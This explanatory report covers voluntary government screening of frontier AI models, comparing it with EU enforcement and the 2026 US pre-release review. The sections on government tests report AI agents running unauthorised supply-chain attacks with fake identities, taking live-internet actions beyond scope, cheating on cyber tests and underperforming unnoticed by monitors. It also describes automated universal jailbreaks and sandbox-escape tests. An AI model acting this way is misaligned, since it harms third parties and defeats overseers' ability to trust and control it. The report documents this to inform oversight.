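# Voluntary screening of AI developers and their models, and its place beside binding regulation

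## What is voluntary screening, and how does it differ from licensing?

In voluntary screening, an outside body examines an AI model, or the company that builds it, and the company may legally refuse. In the United States and Britain, government scientists test some of the most capable models before their public release. They check whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon, and report their findings to the company. The company then decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it as planned.

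A licensing law forbids anyone to develop or release a model without first getting official permission. Voluntary screening requires no such permission, even when the examiner is an intelligence agency and its findings are alarming. Several arrangements fall between the two, including some in which joining is voluntary but brings legal duties.

### Models, developers and releases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Because that level keeps rising, officials have had to decide how to draw the line, and their methods differ. The promises that seven companies made at the White House in 2023 covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a limit that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted at the time. Read literally, it excluded every model then on sale. British testers select models by estimated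 risk, based on the computing power used in training and how widely the developer plans to offer the model. The US review of 2026 uses hacking ability alone, measured against a classified threshold. One country's scheme can therefore cover a model that another's does not.

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides when to release it. European law calls it the "provider". Other businesses, usually called deployers, build the finished model into their own products. Screening concentrates on developers because they hold the model while there is still time to change it.

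Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its public release. Part of that testing concerns safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. If the model only refuses a tester's requests, the tester learns little about what it could do for a user who got past the safeguards. For that reason, developers often give US government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

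The timing of a test matters most for an open-weight model, one whose parameters, or weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download, run and alter. If a test finds a problem after release, a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the weights, the test can still help warn people, but the developer cannot filter or withdraw the copies others have downloaded, and a user with modest skill can remove the safeguards through further training.

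### Four questions about any screening scheme

Screening schemes differ in who examines, what they examine, when they do it, and what follows from a bad result.

Four public bodies appear most often as examiners or enforcers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), housed at NIST, is the US Commerce Department's testing body and the industry's main federal contact on testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside Britain's science ministry, tests leading models before and after release. The June 2026 order made the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic-intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models are capable enough at hacking to come under review. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the sections of the EU's AI Act that bind developers of general-purpose models, and is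 the only one of the four with legal powers over a model's release. Private examiners also work in the field, and the White House accord that six US companies signed in September 2026 provides for audits.

An examiner may look at the model or at the company. Tests of a model measure its dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs CAISI towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The British programme began with a wider scope. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under the body's earlier name, also covers effects on society and the ability of AI systems to act on their own, for instance by copying themselves online. An examination of the company covers matters such as how well it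 protects unreleased weights from thieves and its own staff, and whether it follows the procedures it has announced. Passing one kind of examination is not evidence that the developer would pass the other. A model with excellent safeguards becomes dangerous if someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards, and a company with good security can still release a model that helps a novice with a cyberattack.

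The US and British bodies test models both before and after release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased advanced models. Testing before release lets the developer fix faults before anyone can exploit them. Testing after release catches faults that earlier tests missed, and it is the only option when a developer has declined to share a model in advance.

Voluntary schemes are weakest in what happens after a bad result, as the testers have openly acknowledged. The UK AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it was "not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as "safe", and that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. It called its work a "secondary check". It also keeps its methods confidential, so that developers cannot prepare for the tests, and publishes only selected results. In the US, NIST similarly describes the aim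 of the agreements as "voluntary product improvements". A worrying finding therefore leads to advice, given largely in private. The developer may act on it, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) credits the institute's findings with strengthening safeguards in real systems. But outsiders cannot tell from a model's release alone whether the testers were satisfied.

A developer can also avoid the questions by declining to take part. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in May 2024 that UK AISI could access a model only if the company agreed (Computer Weekly, *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*). The United States had an example two years later, when the White House urged Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, as OpenAI, Google and others were doing (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

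### Five arrangements, from a promise to a licence

The table lists five arrangements in order of legal force. The right-hand column shows who has the legal power to keep a model from the public, which is the practical test of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What it involves | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | The developer announces how it will test and protect its models | The developer |
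| Voluntary screening | An outside body examines the model or the company by agreement | The developer; the examiner can only advise |
| Voluntary code with legal effect | The developer chooses whether to sign, and signing helps it to show that it obeys a law | The developer, and any authority that the underlying law empowers |
| Mandatory testing or disclosure | The law obliges the developer to test the model, report on it or give officials access | The developer, and any authority with power to restrict or withdraw a model |
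| Licence | The law forbids development or release without prior permission | The licensing authority, by withholding permission |

The largest step on this scale is the last one, to licensing, because a developer then needs approval to release a model, whereas under the first four arrangements it may do so if nobody acts. An authority that is short of staff or undecided therefore delays a licensed release, as does one that objects. A mandatory testing law can compel a developer to run tests and hand over the results, but still let it release the model without waiting for approval.

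Europe fits both the third and fourth rows. Developers of general-purpose models have legal duties under the AI Act, and they may sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet them. The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the office can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The office may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in serious cases", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing. This is not licensing, because a developer does not need the office's approval before it releases a model.

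From day to day, the European system may look much like the British one. The European Commission's "first tool of choice" is "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and developers discuss doubts about whether a model complies. The Commission expected these talks to continue or intensify after August. If the talks fail, however, the AI Office can demand what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can only request. How often it does so will depend partly on its staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. By comparison, UK AISI, which cannot compel anyone, reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

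The legal text of the American review places it in the second row. President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), provides for a voluntary framework and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause prevents officials from reading a licensing power into that section, but Congress could still create one. The clause also does not settle how free companies feel to refuse, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Because the scale ranks legal powers, a scheme can sit in the second row even while the government applies considerable pressure by other means.

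### From the 2023 promises to the 2026 review

Formal arrangements began on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the promises set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They agreed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release, partly by independent experts. They also agreed to spend money on protecting unreleased weights and to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. The announcement named no government tester and set no penalty for a company that fell short. The Biden administration presented the promises as a first step. It was already drafting an executive order and said it would seek bipartisan legislation.

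The White House's executive order of 30 October 2023 called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, it also contained provisions for developers to share safety information about their models with the government. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, grew out of this policy.

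Three days after the order, governments took on a role in testing. At Bletchley Park in England, on the second day of the first international summit on AI safety, representatives of ten countries and the European Union met executives from the main American developers and the French company Mistral. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment, for risks to national security, safety and society. China is not listed as a participant. In its press release, the UK government presented the agreement as a move away from leaving judgements about safety "solely with the companies". In the agreement's more cautious text, governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations took place, within their existing legal frameworks, and no company took on an enforceable duty.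 Britain launched its institute at the same summit, and by February 2024 it had two dozen researchers.

American testers obtained their first formal access on 29 August 2024, when the US institute announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. Unlike the 2023 promises, however, they named an examiner and gave it agreed access to the models.

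President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Conference Board, a business research group, attributed the repeal to concern that the order stifled innovation. The testing body that the order had led to survived the repeal. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, complained that "censorship and regulations" had passed for national security, and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. Britain had similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and it too kept its testing voluntary.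 Voluntary testing can evidently survive a change of government, though the new government may change its purpose.

In 2026 the US government moved back towards examining models before release. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Later that month Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI because he disliked the text and feared anything that might "get in the way of" the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He signed a version on 2 June. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a law firm's analysis, traces the policy change to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find serious software flaws and exploit them without human direction. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported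 that officials completed the detailed procedure in August, but they had still not published it by mid-October.

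## What do government testers examine, and what do their tests show?

UK AISI tests frontier models' dangerous abilities, their safeguards, and what they do without being asked. Most of the public evidence about government tests comes from Britain, where UK AISI publishes the designs and numerical results of many of its tests. CAISI had stopped publishing its results by August 2026. The most complete public record of testing on a single model is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026.

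### GPT-6 Astra, from agreement to release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra by arrangement with OpenAI. In September 2025 the institute had described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". OpenAI gave the testers private access to the model with its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, switched off. The testers could also read the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

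GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with it. At that level, a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In an account of the model's development, OpenAI wrote that it could cause serious harm if malicious people used it or if it acted without authorisation. UK AISI has published tests of both risks.

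Its pre-release test covered unauthorised action, particularly supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people's systems depend on. Earlier in the summer, AI agents in cyber tests had tried this against real open-source projects. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team recreated the situation without touching the internet. They had a language model write 100 scenarios. In each one, the tested model receives a hacking exercise and a list of networks it may attack, usually with a summary of many hours of failed attempts. Someone appears to have left internet access on. A second AI model, in most cases Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulates everything the tested model interacts with, including the target network and the people who maintain the open-source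 project. The team ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns each time.

UK AISI counted how often a model got as far as trying to plant malicious code in an outside project. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities, sent in harmless contributions before malicious ones, and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. Some runs ended while a model was still stuck on registering an account, so longer runs might have produced higher shares.

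The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the model would do this for a customer, because the team designed the scenarios to provoke the behaviour and OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of it. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, the model completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs under the usual instructions. When the team added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received a canned reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was automated.

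OpenAI's own tests had found the opposite. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI judged it better at staying within its authorised scope. In the British simulations, GPT-6 Astra overstepped more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings can both be right, because OpenAI tested everyday coding work, while UK AISI used a hard hacking exercise in which the legitimate routes had already failed. A model's average behaviour in ordinary work can improve while its behaviour in a rare and dangerous situation gets worse, which is a good reason to have a second tester choose different situations.

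OpenAI received UK AISI's early results in time for the system card of 3 September. The institute then made its simulations more realistic and published the full findings on 28 September, 25 days after the model's public release, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) and the accompanying report. OpenAI had released the model with the filters on and with a new system that monitors the model for signs of misbehaviour whenever it is used with tools. The company attributed these stronger protections to the Critical rating and to an earlier incident in which one of its models, during a cyber test, acted without permission against Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The protections are therefore weak evidence that the British findings changed the release.

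UK AISI could not have required the developer to show it the chain of thought, turn the filters off or allow more time. It also cannot make developers wait for its findings or explain what they did with them. CAISI has the same limits, so what each body can examine depends on the terms it negotiates with each company.

Findings can still lead to quick repairs when the company shares the testers' aim. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report. Flaws of this kind have a definite fix that costs the company little. If testers find that a model is very good at hacking, there is no comparable fix, and the developer has to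 choose between restricting the model and relying on its safeguards.

### CAISI's agreements, staff and money

CAISI's five announced partners are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026, a spokesperson described the two oldest partnerships, with OpenAI and Anthropic, as "ongoing" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

The agreements provide for joint research and testing, and they allow tests in classified environments. A chemist at a public institute can judge whether a model's answer is correct, but judging whether it would advance a weapons programme may require classified knowledge, which testers can use only in a secure facility. Specialists from other parts of government may take part in the tests. According to NIST, they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that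 CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security.

CAISI had conducted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. That total doesn't show how many of the tests came before a release or how often the testers found something serious.

The centre does this work on $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the director's job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

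By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would leave the centre for the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

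Critics of the move fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Neither group has much evidence yet. While CAISI publishes no results, outsiders have little chance of noticing if anyone has toned them down. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing.

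### UK AISI's partners and publications

By February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before their release. Two months later it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and to share research and access to models. By the end of that year, the two bodies had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The partnership continued after the change of US administration. In July 2026 the two bodies published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

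Besides its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, UK AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. It announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own agreement with Microsoft. The UK AISI partnership covers tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand harm from AI.

Testers can examine open-weight models without a partnership with the developer, because anyone can download them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing a closed model therefore also helps testers roughly predict what models anyone can download will be able to do half a year later, without a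 company's filters. This makes the findings useful even when the developer's own release is well protected.

### Hazards and methods

In the simplest method, the question set, testers put hundreds of questions to a model and a program scores the answers. This is quick and easy to repeat, and it shows what the model knows, though not whether it can carry out a plan. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a standard test) and the first from its partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as a tool to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry.

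To test hacking ability, testers prefer to give a model tasks to complete. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a system to reach a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model must work its way through a simulated network over many steps. Testers usually run these tasks with the filters off.

Testers keep a model's filters on when they test its safeguards. Experts look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that make the model give help it should refuse. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, even against the best-defended systems. Safeguard results are best considered alongside capability results, because a model that scores very high on hacking but has strong filters may be less dangerous to the public than a weaker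 model that anyone can jailbreak in an afternoon.

Trials with human users measure the difference a model makes to people. To test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers can give it to one group, limit a second to ordinary internet search, and compare how far each gets. UK AISI has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. Such trials take time and require recruiting participants, so they are better suited to research between releases than to tests that must finish before a launch.

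UK AISI has studied whether developers of open-weight protein models, which predict or design proteins, can keep dangerous knowledge out of them by removing certain data before training. It reported in October 2026 that this filtering was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but that further training by a user might undo it. On the same day it published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection than it seems to.

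Loss of control is the possibility that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. It is harder to test because it concerns what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. UK AISI has tested for separate abilities and tendencies related to it. RepliBench, a 2025 test, measures the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. SandboxEscapeBench, from March 2026, measures whether an agent can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run it. In April 2026 the institute reported on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research if asked to help with it. The simulations with GPT-6 Astra are part of this work.

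### Eight months of cyber results

UK AISI's cyber results changed quickly in 2026. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. At the end of that month it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks 71.4% of the time on average, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 finished one reverse-engineering task, which involves taking a program apart to work out how it functions, in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, and UK AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours. It also became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks. Two companies reached the same level in the same month, which matters more than the gap of under three points between their models. UK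 AISI also concluded that the gains were not limited to a single family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for the model to find, but UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberate way in. To get through, a model had to find a route the designers did not know about.

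| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models as Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post by the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

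Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The testers had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The result shows that these models can break into a well-built network on their own. It doesn't show whether they could do so unnoticed, or whether a member of the public could get the released version to try. Even so, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on the same range, is hard to dismiss.

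UK AISI published these results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. They came too late to inform the public before the launch, but they were still useful to network defenders. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

### Short tests, and models that recognise them

UK AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Four days is short for tasks of this size, because a single run of GPT-6 Astra's median length would take almost half that time. Testers can run many copies at once, but they have little time to study the first results and try again with better tools or instructions.

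Limits on computing power have a similar effect. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute showed that raising the cap on how much an agent may compute changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast AI seems to be advancing. Earlier work with the security company Irregular had suggested the same. Failure in a test with little time or computing power is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, while a success does not need to be discounted for these limits. UK AISI has since released a tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are stable. This helps testers use their computing power where it adds most, but it does not give them more time for testing.

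A success can also mislead if the model cheated, because one that reaches the answer by a route the testers did not intend may lack the skill they meant to measure. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. To catch cheating, someone has to read the transcripts of the runs, which can be very long, and UK AISI has published software to help.

Models also notice that they are in a test. In April 2026 UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that can work out so much about its surroundings may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

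The simulations with GPT-6 Astra show how difficult it is to correct for this. The model often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, pointed out genuine errors in the simulation, and sometimes said it was attacking because the setting wasn't real. If so, the 29.2% overstates what it would do to a real target. But its stated reasons were unreliable. In one run it dismissed a code as fake because it had 63 characters, when it had 64. It also attacked some targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues conclude that awareness of the simulation may explain part of the rise from earlier models, but they cannot determine how much. They had the second AI model correct its mistakes as it went along, and they examined the tested model's statements one message at a time after finding that their tools missed some of them. They also argue that the model broke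 its instructions whether or not it thought the setting was real.

Deliberate underperformance would be a more serious problem, because it would make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to hold back in tests, could do so without its monitors noticing. The company's findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that the model can hold back, but not that it does so unprompted. UK AISI has run an exercise that tested ten detection methods on models that might be underperforming. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to write incriminating things there. Access to that reasoning, one of the most valuable things a developer can give an outside tester, may therefore be becoming less useful.

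### A danger the testers had not planned for

In July 2026 UK AISI came across a serious hazard while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs of seven models. The testers had switched off the cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

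UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, beginning on 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. UK AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on people staying alert.

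The design of the test contributed to the agents' overstepping. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were sound. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. UK AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to revisit that judgement. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, so three days passed between the first action and the alarm.

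UK AISI was testing for hacking skill and learned about deception from a network alert. It has since promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It also planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A first version of the supply-chain simulation was ready quickly, in time for GPT-6 Astra's release about five weeks after the alarm, but it covers only the danger that had just appeared. Souly and colleagues write that they are "very unlikely to have discovered all forms" of unwanted behaviour, and that they are working on ways to search more widely.

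The incident also showed that testing carries risk, because the testers had removed protections that the public versions have. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day as UK AISI.

### Before the test and after the release

A test before public release may come too late to prevent harm inside the company. Developers use new models on their own networks to write code and run further tests well before customers get them. The incident at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing, and Souly and colleagues also cite cases from testing at Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI afterwards introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of all internal use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. It paused internal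 work that did not meet the new rules until the teams complied.

The testers acknowledge this gap. After its own incident, UK AISI wrote that harm may come from agents used in internal research as well as from misuse of public models. It also said it wants to find problems before companies deploy a model internally. A team at the institute has attacked the monitoring systems that some developers use on their internal agents, and it published early lessons in July 2026. But in both Britain and the United States, the company decides how early to bring in the testers.

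Products also keep changing after a release. On 29 September, 26 days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended the system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. These agents give the same model more time and more chances to act than a chat does. Attackers learn too, and a technique like UK AISI's automated jailbreaking can weaken safeguards that held in the last tests. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which guards against the return of old weaknesses but not against new methods.

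UK AISI's later work on GPT-6 Astra shows the value of testing again after release. The September report covered what the model did without permission. In the Zero Energy tests, the model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. Those results appeared three months after the model's public release. By then, OpenAI had launched a successor that did the same job in about a third of the time.

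## How does the US pre-release review work?

The June 2026 order gave American officials a second way to test models before release, separate from CAISI's agreements with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a new model is good enough at hacking to need special handling. If it is, the developer can share the model first with the government, then with selected organisations that run or defend important networks, and finally with everyone else. The aim is to let defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model to look for them.

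Section 3 of the order sets out the steps in about a page. The working details are in the review framework, which the White House has kept from the public.

### The steps in section 3

Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build a test and a procedure. The White House assigned the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

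The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a set threshold on the test is a covered frontier model. The NSA director chooses the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Pentagon. The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. It refers only to "the Federal Government", although the NSA is the obvious candidate.

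Developers cannot find the threshold in any public document. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit suing to obtain the review framework, notes in its complaint that the order does not define "covered frontier models". A developer therefore has to ask whether its model is covered, which it can do while the model is still in development. Officials may share their assessments "as appropriate" but have not promised to explain them. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside this review. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

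If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Officials must then meet "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These terms should reduce the risk that an unreleased frontier model, which would be valuable to rival companies and foreign spies, leaks from a government office. The order does not settle whether officials receive the weights or only use the model on the developer's servers, or whether they test it with the filters off. It also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a company whose model leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

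The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Under the order, early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but there are no criteria for choosing partners. Another section tells officials to help public agencies and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain covered models where appropriate. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. Without one, several partners might find the same flaw while nobody fixed it.

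Section 3 ends with the clause that rules out a mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal-affairs site, argued that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt. If so, the clause reassures companies more than it restrains officials. It also applies only to section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

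### When the 30 days run

The order provides for government access to models up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The public release comes later, and the order sets no interval between the two releases, so the government can have a model for much more than 30 days before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Fortune (2026) wrote that the government could vet models "for up to a month before their public release", and The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* likewise described companies submitting models 30 days before release.

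The White House may have contributed to the confusion. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives a different account, which it attributes to a White House fact sheet. In that account, the government and the trusted partners both get up to 30 days of early access before the public release. The review framework may follow that version, but a fact sheet cannot change the wording of the signed order.

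Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March 2027, decides to take part and uses the full 30 days.

| Date | Step | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer asks whether its model is a covered frontier model | How early in development it should ask |
| 15 March | Officials reply that the model is covered | How long they may take, and whether the developer can see the score or contest it |
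| 20 March | The government's 30 days of access begin | Whether officials get the weights, and whether the filters are off |
| 19 April | Trusted partners receive the model | Who qualifies, and who decides if the developer and officials disagree |
| 17 May | The developer releases the model to the public | How long the partners' head start should last |

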